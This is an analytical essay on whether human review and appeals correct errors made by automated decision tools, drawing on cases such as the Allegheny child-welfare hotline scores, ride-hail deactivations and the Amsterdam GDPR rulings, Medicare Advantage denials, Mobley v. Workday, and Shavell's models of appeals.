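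Asking officials to explain rejections is reasonable, because the explanations could show managers which rules produce bad recommendations. But the department could ask for a short reason for either decision, so that accepting a recommendation isn't quicker than rejecting it.

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the regulator to act against IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses when reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* focuses on the large-scale processing of personal data. Computer Weekly reports that the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools.

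### A hotline where staff noticed wrong scores

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of being placed outside the home reaches 18, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". A worker who doesn't want to investigate it then needs a supervisor's approval, so disagreeing takes extra effort here too.

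For some time, a fault in the software turned certain inputs into zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Their analysis excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate.

| Reports | Share investigated |
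|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Those labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11–15 | around 30% |

Workers therefore overruled 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. The 34% includes mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must be somewhat lower, and the gap between correct and mistaken labels somewhat wider than nine points.

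Officials did better with scores that were too low. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points below the correct one, they were as likely to investigate as if the software had labelled the investigation mandatory. The visits that followed suggest they had noticed real problems. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

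When scores were too high, the workers showed no clear ability to spot the error except at the top of the scale. Most families wrongly given a mandatory label still faced an investigation, although some of the reports about them may have deserved one for reasons the score did not cover.

The hotline workers had advantages over the Polish clerks. They heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the correct information remained even when the software had read it as zero. The Polish clerks had an interview of about five minutes, mainly to fill in the questionnaire that produced the score. The hotline workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. Spanish officers hear the woman's account, but according to AlgorithmWatch few have training in gender-based violence.

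This comparison fits with *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the Polish tool, which argues that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their circumstances. The article groups the influences on the clerks into policy, organization, professionalism and technology.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' conditions, so they can't say which of the advantages mattered most. They also ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. If prior experience was decisive, an agency could gradually lose this protection through staff turnover, without changing the software or the rules.

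The workers also corrected individual reports, apparently without discovering the fault behind them. The tool showed only the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed the zeros if it had also shown the inputs, but might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

### What an override rate can and can't show

Suppose two agencies each process 10,000 cases a year, and staff at each override the software in 100 of them, always correctly. Both agencies report an override rate of 1%. But if the software was wrong in 110 cases at the first agency and 2,000 at the second, staff caught 91% of its errors at the first and 5% at the second.

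More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that staff correct, and *f* the share of right outputs that they change by mistake. The override rate is then

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An agency usually knows only *r*. But the last term can't be negative, so *c* is at most *r* / *e*. Even a rough estimate of *e*, the software's error rate, therefore gives an upper bound on how much the reviewers caught.

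For the early Polish figure, *r* is 0.58%. Clerks could have openly corrected half of the wrong profiles only if no more than 1.16% of profiles were wrong. If 10% were wrong, they openly corrected at most 5.8% of them, or at most 40% with the later ceiling of 4%. An error rate near 1% is hard to believe, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry had tuned the formula to divide the unemployed into groups of a chosen size. So in Poland the low rate does point to nominal review, though the clerks used unrecorded workarounds and so corrected more errors than these limits allow for.

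Spain's 5% override rate supports a weaker conclusion, because without a good estimate of how many scores are too low, we can't tell whether officers catch most of the errors or very few. The drop in overrides among overworked officers is better evidence of weak review.

A high override rate can also be misleading. The European recruiters and bankers in the previous section often disagreed with their AI but gained nothing from it. The hotline's 34% is encouraging only because workers departed from wrong labels more often than from right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues could show this only because the fault had produced wrong scores that they could recalculate.

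Green (2022) proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all, show empirically that the proposed human oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval before adopting it. Under that rule, the Polish ministry would have had to show in advance that clerks would notice and correct wrong profiles despite having five minutes per interview and having to justify every change in writing.

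## What happens when software removes a worker?

Ride-hail and delivery platforms can end someone's work by blocking an account, and often hear the worker's side only afterwards. In Chicago, about one in thirty removed drivers has returned. In Seattle, most drivers who had help from a union got their accounts back, but typically after almost four months. The companies argue that quick removal protects passengers. In July 2026, a federal judge stopped New York City from enforcing a law that would have slowed removals.

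### From the flag to the ban

A deactivation starts with a trigger, such as a fraud score, a passenger's complaint, an expired document, or a selfie that software can't match to the driver's photo on file. In the Economic Hardship Reporting Project and Capital & Main's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026), the driver Gregory Hardin says that Uber flagged his account because he had logged in from another device, his new iPhone. Uber deactivated him two weeks after he bought the phone. An unfamiliar device can mean that someone else is using the account, so the flag may have been reasonable, but somebody still had to check whether Hardin had just bought a new phone.

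Uber also removed two drivers who had valid new licences, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). Moises Butron's new licence left out the middle initial that was on his old one. Valorie Maloney's new licence showed her married name.

Drivers in Chicago say that ride-hail companies block their accounts as soon as an allegation arrives, instead of leaving them open during the investigation. NBC Chicago's *‘Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless* reports that when one company deactivates a driver, the city immediately suspends the chauffeur licence that the driver needs for every ride-hail app.

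A removal notice may explain very little. Maloney's said only that Uber had deactivated her for fraud. Ceresa Cohran, a mother of four, found her Uber account blocked on 6 April 2024. It took her three weeks to learn that a passenger had accused her of spitting, which she denies. She turned to Lyft, which removed her two weeks later and wrote that it had no information about the underlying incident. Her car was repossessed, and she almost lost her house.

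Drivers say they have to appeal through the app or by email. Lyft told NBC Chicago that it may reactivate a driver if new evidence would change the original decision. Someone in Cohran's position would find this condition hard to meet, because she can't gather evidence about an incident that nobody has described to her. Lyft says it phones drivers during an investigation and emails those it can't reach. Uber says people review every appeal. Hardin sent Uber a long written appeal and repeated emails, without success.

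The process ends in reinstatement or a permanent ban, though a company can choose to lift even an old ban. Joe Covington had been trying to return to Uber since 2022. The company said his vehicle inspection document contained altered dates, which he denies. After ABC7 Chicago took up his case, Uber reinstated him because it had banned him "under previous policies". It also reinstated Butron, Maloney and most of the other drivers whose cases the station forwarded. The station had sent Uber Butron's and Maloney's documents, which Uber could have requested and checked itself.

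Uber told the station that "detection systems" may flag a driver first, but that it removes nobody without human review and that a human reviewer made the errors in these cases. This explanation blames the reviewer, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict, and doesn't explain why anyone doubted the licences. If the software treats a changed name as a sign of forgery, other drivers who have married or renewed a licence may still be locked out because they did not contact a television station. Uber says it is improving its fraud detection and will let drivers request additional reviews.

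Warehouse employees have faced a similar process. In April 2019 Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that Amazon's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the process. Such a supervisor is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, because the dismissal goes ahead unless she acts. Unlike a platform's fraud reviewer, she can speak to the worker in person, and an early warning gives her time to ask why his rate has dropped. It is unclear how often supervisors used this power, and Amazon's practice may have changed since 2019.

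### The Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola

Drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged this kind of human review in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, and other articles entitle the person to information about how such decisions work. The drivers' rights therefore depended partly on whether anyone had really reviewed the software's findings.

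James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led three cases against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hail company, for fuller access to the drivers' personal data, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). The district court ruled in March 2021. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, said the Ola ruling was the first he knew of in which a court found that workers were subject to automated decision-making under Article 22. They could therefore demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The drivers lost on this point against Uber because the court accepted that Uber's staff had reviewed the removals.

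An order that the same court published a month later, on 14 April 2021, seems to contradict that judgment. It was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not appear. *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) reports that the court treated a group of removals as solely automated, gave Uber one week to undo them and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs. The removed drivers included five from Britain, who argued that Uber had accused them of fraud because of mistaken information from its technology and had never given them proper evidence (Butler, 2021, *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*). The judges had not heard Uber's account of its reviewers, so the order settled little about whether the reviewers' work was meaningful.

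The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the three earlier cases on 4 April 2023. According to Uber's account, as summarised by the law firm BDK Advokati in *Uber judgment*, software called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to look for fraud, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the staff to analyse facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed a fraud. As described, this procedure is better than most of the review discussed so far, because it involves two people and requires independent evidence.

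Uber notified the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, records no personal contact between the company and the drivers. The drivers told the court they'd had no chance to give their views or contest the decision. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation used by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised Ekker on the case. The court therefore classed the decisions as solely automated and overturned the earlier finding in Uber's favour.

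The lack of contact matters because often only the driver knows the innocent explanation for a suspicious trip. If both of Uber's reviewers read the same file, the second adds little, and they might have learned much more by calling the driver.

Uber said that specially trained safety staff had reviewed the flagged accounts, and pointed out that the court had confirmed that humans carried out the review. This is compatible with the ruling, because the judges accepted that employees took part but considered their role minor.

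Both companies had also argued that information about their fraud detection was a trade secret and would help people evade it. The concern is reasonable, since a driver who knows exactly which patterns raise a fraud score can avoid them. In the Ola case, drivers had asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and information on how the company allocated trips, as WageIndicator notes. The court nevertheless considered the companies' secrecy disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals and penalties do to drivers. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), says that the court largely granted the drivers' requests. Uber had to disclose which factors it had considered and how much weight they carried at an aggregate level, which is much less than publishing its software.

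Uber did not comply, and on 5 October 2023 the district court held that it owed €584,000, or 146 days at €4,000 a day, and refused to cap the penalties. The main account is *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the drivers. It says that Uber gave two drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but none about the automated part. Uber again denied that the decisions were automated, and again cited security and trade secrets. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately because it did not want to reveal its business model.

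These penalties were for failing to explain the removals, and they did not restore the drivers' accounts. A driver who receives an explanation still has to contest the decision. By then, more than two and a half years had passed since the first judgments. A driver who depends on the app for rent can't wait that long, and few drivers could have afforded the litigation without a union.

### How many drivers come back?

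Capital & Main obtained figures from the city of Chicago on a much larger group, the more than 30,000 ride-hail drivers whom platforms deactivated there between 1 January 2019 and 20 July 2026. About 3.5% of them returned. Journalists at DePaul University had earlier obtained a similar figure, which NBC Chicago published. Of 20,659 drivers who lost their chauffeur licence after a deactivation by Uber or Lyft between 2019 and 2024, 3.7% got it back.

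The success rate of appeals cannot be calculated from the 3.5% figure, because the data do not include the number of drivers who appealed. Some probably did not appeal because they had found other work or knew that the complaint against them was true. The data also do not show how many drivers deserved removal. If nearly all of them had forged documents or attacked passengers, a rate of 3.5% would be acceptable.

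The recorded reasons don't settle this, because 4,131 of the deactivations up to 2024, or one in five, fell into a catch-all category for public-safety concerns that the city's rules do not list. An outsider can't tell from that label whether a driver threatened a passenger or braked too hard. Chicago's rules provide for a hearing before the city revokes a licence, but drivers say immediate deactivation and the automatic suspension bypass it.

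Seattle provides better evidence on what happens when someone represents a driver. A 2021 ordinance gave ride-hail drivers there the right to challenge a deactivation through arbitration, and the city funded a resolution centre, run by the Drivers Union, to support that right. Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, analysed about 1,400 deactivation cases from July 2021 to January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16. About 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back, according to Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*.

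The 80% reinstatement rate counts justified deactivations as well as mistaken ones. More than half of the cases concerned what Schwartz called minor issues, such as an expired licence, a scanned copy of a document instead of the original, or a false finding in a background check. A company that blocks a driver with an expired licence and readmits him after he renews it has made no mistake, but a false finding in a background check is a real error.

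Paperwork can't explain all of the 80%, however. About 44% of the cases involved passenger or vehicle safety, including complaints, reports of reckless driving and refusals to carry a service animal. Even if all of the other 56% ended in reinstatement, the remaining 24 points would have to come from the safety cases. So if both percentages describe the same cases, drivers regained access in more than half of the cases where the company had cited safety. Some of these may have been compromises or second chances, but it seems unlikely that the companies would have readmitted so many drivers they still considered dangerous.

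Among drivers who returned, the median suspension lasted 111 days, or almost 16 weeks. A suspension that long would cost Marta, the invented driver in the first section, about €10,300 in lost income at her earnings of €650 a week. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that helps labour organizers estimate such losses from a driver's earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation. The estimate gives the driver a sum to claim, which is a necessary step towards restoration, but someone still has to make the company pay it.

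Anwar Abdella, a Seattle driver, waited about eleven months for Uber to reactivate his account. Uber removed him in September 2022 after two drunk passengers attacked him and then called the police. Officers soon found that he was not at fault. He says Uber did not respond to his inquiries until the following March, when the resolution centre helped him, and did not reactivate his account until August. Even then, he could not drive until someone had processed his updated documents.

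The union's effect is less certain. Lyft criticized the study for looking only at the centre's cases and leaving out the other ways drivers could request a review. The objection is fair, because measuring the effect of representation requires comparing the 80% with the rate for similar drivers who appealed alone. The centre may also have attracted drivers with strong cases. *FareShare* cites the study when it states that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal, but it omits that these drivers had union support.

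The survey gives some reason to think that help matters. In the Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023), 80% of respondents said they could reach a helpful representative at the centre, while only 23% strongly agreed that they could settle an unfair removal with the companies themselves. The union is an interested party, and the comparison exaggerates the gap because the second figure counts only strong agreement. But 83% of respondents did not speak English as their first language, and they may well have done better with a representative than with an app.

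Schwartz and colleagues also found that the companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour regained their accounts more often. They think this is because the companies removed drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. Lyft disputes this conclusion. Differences in who sought the union's help could also have produced part of the pattern.

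The Chicago and Seattle rates have different denominators, so they could both be true of the same city. If platforms remove 1,000 drivers, a union helps 50 of them, and 40 of those 50 return but no one else does, the success rate is 80% among assisted drivers and 4% among all removed drivers. Calculating the correction rate would also require knowing how many of the 1,000 had done nothing to justify removal.

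### The safety objection

Companies have a good argument for blocking first and investigating later. If a passenger reports that a driver assaulted her, and the company lets him keep working while it investigates, he may assault someone else. That harm can't be undone, whereas the company can at least give back pay to a driver it wrongly suspended. Suspensive effect involves the same trade-off, but the harm it risks is a fraudulent fare rather than violence.

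New York City's Local Law 52 of 2026 would have prohibited large ride-hail companies from deactivating most drivers without just cause and 14 days' notice, and given drivers a way to seek reinstatement. Uber sued in June 2026, arguing in its complaint that the law would shield drivers who behave dangerously or threateningly, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Sues New York City Over ‘Reckless’ Driver Protection Law* (2026).

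The law had exceptions, but Uber also objected to its procedure. Quartz (2026) reports that drivers could have triggered a city inquiry that presumed every deactivation wrongful until the company proved otherwise, which Uber called a "kangaroo court". Uber also opposed having to show drivers under investigation what riders had said about them, saying this could endanger riders' privacy and help fraudsters avoid detection. It warned that more than 12,000 drivers removed after July 2019 could ask to come back.

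The burden of proof matters most when a passenger accuses a driver and there are no witnesses. If the company must prove the accusation, some guilty drivers will keep their accounts, but if the driver must disprove it, any passenger who wants a refund can get him removed with a false one. For fraud flags and document checks, putting the burden on the company seems easier to justify, because it holds the trip data and knows why its software raised the flag. The privacy concern is also real, but a driver who is told nothing can spend weeks asking, as Cohran did for three. A company could often describe the alleged conduct without sharing the passenger's exact words, though the driver may still guess who complained.

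Judge Woods blocked the law in July, shortly before it was due to take effect on the 28th. *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes his finding that the companies were likely to show that the law "protects a narrow class of drivers" and so does not serve the broader public interest, as the US Constitution requires of a law that severely impairs private contracts. *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (Mealey's, 2026) reports the same reason. Lyft said it was pleased that the court had recognized "serious safety concerns", but a ruling about contracts is weak evidence that 14 days' notice would endanger passengers.

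The injunction is also preliminary, and unions have asked a federal appeals court to lift it (Law360, *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*). The city faces a separate suit from Uber, Instacart and Amazon over a law on removing delivery workers (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*).

Seattle dealt with the safety objection by treating dangerous conduct separately. Its 2023 ordinance covers delivery workers and some other app-based workers but excludes ride-hail drivers. The Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026) reproduces the main provisions. Before deactivating a worker, a company must investigate fairly and objectively and show that the worker more likely than not broke a written rule. The penalty must be proportionate and account for the worker's history. A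 company may not deactivate workers for turning down offers or solely because of their average customer rating.

The company can block a worker's account immediately for "egregious misconduct" and investigate afterwards, normally within 14 days. Such misconduct includes endangering someone's safety, threats, harassment and intentionally causing economic harm. Economic harm probably covers most fraud, so a courier wrongly flagged for fraud could still have her account blocked immediately. If the investigation took two weeks, Marta would lose €1,300, compared with €10,300 over a 111-day suspension. It would be reasonable to ask a company to repay the two weeks' income to workers it clears.

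On 4 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed a lower court's refusal to block the ordinance. Uber and Instacart argued that the city was compelling speech by requiring them to give workers a written deactivation policy, and that the requirement for the policy to be reasonably related to safety and efficiency was too vague. They did not challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations in this appeal. The majority held that the ordinance regulates conduct, namely the deactivation of accounts, and that any burden on speech is incidental. It expressed no view on whether the ordinance is good policy. Judge Bennett agreed that the ordinance was clear enough, but thought that it did compel speech and would have sent the case back to the lower court.

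The New York and Seattle rulings don't conflict, since one was decided on contracts and the other on speech and vagueness. The Ninth Circuit also mentioned that a passenger can judge whether a ride was safe, while someone who receives a meal at the door has little idea how the courier drove. Ratings are a better safety signal for ride-hail than for delivery, so a rule that suits couriers may need changes to suit ride-hail drivers.

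Nobody yet knows how well Seattle's approach works. *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (Morse, 2026) reports that a stay was in place during the appeal and that in June 2026 the city was opposing a request to revisit the ruling. The city's labour office also can't enforce the ban on unwarranted deactivations until June 2027, though the ordinance lets workers sue.

Ride-hail drivers in Seattle now use a statewide process instead. An agreement lets Uber drivers appeal if they lose access for three or more days, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. Uber and the Driver Resource Center have 30 days to settle the matter informally. If they can't, Uber must show just cause in a formal process with third-party dispute resolution. Illinois adopted a law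 in August 2026 that will give drivers a path to union representation in such disputes. The EU's Platform Work Directive and California's SB 947 regulate automated decisions about workers more broadly.

Washington's agreement excludes deactivations for assault, harassment, discrimination, fraud, or driving under the influence from its appeal process. This answers much of the safety objection, but it also excludes many of the drivers who most need an appeal. The state's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* page words several of these exclusions in terms of allegations, so a false accusation can be enough to deny a driver an appeal. A Washington driver might therefore have no right to this appeal if Uber mistook his valid licence for a deliberate forgery, though he could appeal if he had let his licence expire.

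## How many wrong decisions do appeals correct?

The Chicago and Seattle figures don't give the correction rate, which is the share of all wrong decisions that someone eventually reverses. An appeal can reverse a wrong decision only if the person learns of it, contests it and wins, so

correction rate = share of wronged people who learn of the decision × share of those who appeal × share of those who win

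Suppose an organization makes 10,000 adverse decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. Of the wronged people, 80% are notified, 25% of those 800 appeal, and 60% of those 200 win. Appeals therefore correct 120 errors, or 12%, and leave the other 880 in place. If people also appeal 450 of the 9,000 correct decisions and win 5% of those appeals, reviewers mistakenly overturn about 22 correct decisions.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | All decisions |
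|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Reversed | 120 | 22 | 142 |

The organization knows only the last column. It can use that column to calculate the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse (142 / 650, or about 22%). It can't calculate the error rate (10%) or the correction rate (12%), because both require the number of wrong decisions.

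People therefore tend to use the overturn rate in place of the other two. A critic may conclude from it that the software is wrong 22% of the time, which is more than twice the actual rate. The organization may point out that it reversed only 142 of 10,000 decisions and call the software 98.6% accurate, which counts every unappealed decision as correct. To find the actual error rate, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the 9,350 unappealed decisions, about 8.6% of which are wrong.

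The overturn rate can also rise as the process gets worse. If the organization introduces a form that takes three hours to fill in, perhaps only 60 people with very strong cases will appeal, and 54 of them will win. The overturn rate will then be 90%, but the correction rate will have dropped to 5.4%.

### Coverage denials in Medicare Advantage

Health insurance has much better data on appeals than employment does, because the US government makes some insurers report them. Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Nearly all of its 33 million members need prior authorization for some services, which is the insurer's agreement in advance to cover them. The health-policy organization KFF found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully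 or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Only 11.5% of the denials led to an appeal, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals reversed 9.3% of all denials, or about 380,000. Another 3.6 million denials were never appealed, and the share of wrong denials that appeals corrected depends on how many of those were wrong. If none were, appeals corrected nearly every error. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected about 11.5% of the errors. The actual share is probably between these two, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If 30% of all denials were wrong, it would be at most 9.3 / 30, or 31%.

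It is also unclear how many of the reversed denials were mistakes by the insurer. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan and supplied it on appeal, the insurer may have been right to refuse at first on the evidence it had, even though the patient had to wait for care she needed.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorization for far fewer services. Its most recent comparable appeals data are from 2022. The last column in the table below is the product of the other two.

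| Denied requests | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: some hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: some medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

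Within traditional Medicare, appeals over equipment succeeded most often but reversed the smallest share of denials, because so few people made them. Appeal results also vary widely among Medicare Advantage insurers. At Kaiser, which is unusual in generally running its own hospitals, 1.6% of denials led to an appeal and 51.0% of appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed 0.8% of denials. Some members of Congress want to penalize insurers whose denials are overturned too often on appeal. Penalties might make insurers more careful with first decisions, but insurers could also improve their figures by rejecting good appeals.

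These data are of almost no use for judging software, because they are totals for whole insurance contracts and don't separate denials that software recommended from the rest. KFF does mention that insurers use AI to review requests. The overturn rate has stayed above 80% since 2019, so any spread of AI in that time has had no obvious effect on it. That is weak evidence, because the totals could hide large changes in particular services. In January 2026 the government began testing AI and similar tools for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states. The test introduces the software and the approval requirement together for the services it covers, so it will be hard to tell which caused any wrongful denials.

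### Applicants who don't know that software rejected them

Patients know when their insurer has refused coverage, but rejected job applicants seldom know whether software scored them. If 5% of wrongly rejected applicants learned enough to contest the decision, and the other shares were the same as in the first example, appeals would correct 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75% of the errors, or about 7 or 8 in 1,000. The employer would usually have filled the post by the time an appeal succeeded.

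*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in San Francisco, shows how hard it is to challenge such rejections later. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Some of the rejections allegedly came within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, citing Reuters). Judge Rita Lin threw out the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

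Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. One of these tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin wrote in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that software can take part in a decision even if it can't reject anyone automatically. A "low" score could therefore count as a refusal to recommend the applicant.

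That order, of 16 May 2025, let the age claim go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which people have to join individually. Its only immediate effect was to let lawyers notify applicants aged 40 and over. The employers had not told people that software might have affected their applications, and the order partly made up for that. In a press release of 17 February 2026, the law firm Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026) gave 7 March as the deadline for joining. More than 15,000 people joined. Workday had speculated that the group might number hundreds of millions, so even with a court's help, only a tiny fraction of those potentially affected may have come forward.

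Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists several rulings that followed in 2026. In June Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California law, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that applicants cannot, as HR Dive notes, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. The plaintiffs asked Lin on 14 September to certify a class. She has not yet done so, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that a judge has given the go-ahead for a class action.

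Workday opposed that request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the two filings by the small news site Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that each employer decides whether to switch the features on, and that there is "no evidence" that they scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

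The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than it seems, because people joined the case after employers rejected them. Their accounts would consist mostly of rejections whether or not the software was biased. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeed with the features on and off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it. Lin has also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The applicants therefore have to prove a statistical effect without some of the most useful evidence.

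Mobley's run of rejections can't replace that evidence. The plaintiffs say that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had an average, independent chance of success, the odds against 100 straight rejections would have been more than 2,000 to 1. But an applicant who is a poor fit for one job is often a poor fit for similar ones. So the rejections are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show whether the software caused them.

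If the plaintiffs win, the court could make Workday pay compensation or change its tools. Changing the tools would help future applicants, but it would be harder to put past applicants back where they would have been, because the collective reaches back to September 2020 and the employers, which control the jobs, are not defendants. Someone who was 58 in 2020 is now 64 and may have retired early. For many past applicants, money is probably the closest available substitute.

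### Shavell's argument for appeals

Appeals can be worth having even if they miss most errors. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that people who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was wrong, and that an appeals process uses this knowledge. If wronged people appeal more often than others, the second tribunal can correct mistakes at low cost, because it reviews only a few cases and they contain many of the errors. Making first decisions more carefully would raise the cost of every case.

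In the first example, 31% of the appealed decisions are wrong, compared with 10% of all decisions. If reviewers re-examined 650 random cases instead, they would come across about 65 errors and, with the same 60% success rate, correct about 39 of them, compared with 120 when they review appeals.

Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment*, sets out when the sorting is perfect. Call the gain that a wronged person expects from appealing *G*, the gain that anyone else expects *g*, and the cost of an appeal *c*. Only wronged people appeal if

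*G* > *c* > *g*

Suppose a worker could recover €2,000 by appealing, with a 60% chance of winning if the decision was wrong and a 5% chance if it was right. The expected gain from appealing is then €1,200 for a wronged worker (*G*) and €100 for any other worker (*g*). If an appeal costs €300 in time and lost work, only wronged workers will appeal. If it costs €50, everyone will appeal, but adding a €100 fee would deter those with bad cases. If it costs €1,500, nobody will appeal, but a €600 subsidy would make it worthwhile for wronged workers.

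The model assumes that people know about the decision and have some idea whether it was wrong, which most job applicants don't. Charging everyone the same fee also means assuming that they can all afford it equally well. A driver who has just lost her only income may be unable to pay €100 for an appeal worth €1,200 to her, while a driver with savings can easily pay. Hübert (2019) shows in a formal model that when the losing side decides whether to appeal, a judge who strongly dislikes being reversed may favour whichever party has more resources.

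Small losses also go uncorrected. If an appeal costs €300 and has a 60% chance of winning, it makes financial sense only for losses above €500. If a faulty pay rule takes €400 from each of 1,000 workers, they lose €400,000 in total, but none of them has a financial reason to appeal.

Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1995), argued that the sorting undermines itself. If only wronged people appeal, a sensible judge will infer from the appeal alone that the decision was wrong, and reverse it. But then everyone has a reason to appeal, and the judge can no longer infer anything from an appeal. Shavell answered that judges should decide on the record and ignore the appeal itself. Courts can have such a rule, but it is less clear who would enforce it in a company's complaints department.

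Medicare Advantage provides a rough check on Schwartz's account. If it is right, a high success rate should attract many more appeals. Appellants have won more than 80% of the time for six years, but the share of denials that people appealed rose only from 7.5% to 11.5%. Patients who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, not known their odds, or been too ill. For patients who needed the care, the low number of appeals seems a bigger problem than a large number of weak ones would be.

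The possibility of an appeal may also affect the first decision. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell models a decision-maker who knows when people will appeal and so keeps each decision just close enough to the correct one to avoid an appeal. In the simplest version of the model, nobody ever appeals. One of his examples is a supervisor deciding on an employee's promotion. He adds that the threat of appeal is weaker when only one side can appeal, as with claims for US Social Security benefits, because it affects only decisions against that side. Management decisions are usually one-sided in this way, since a worker can contest a wrongful dismissal but nobody appeals when software wrongly leaves a dishonest driver on the platform.

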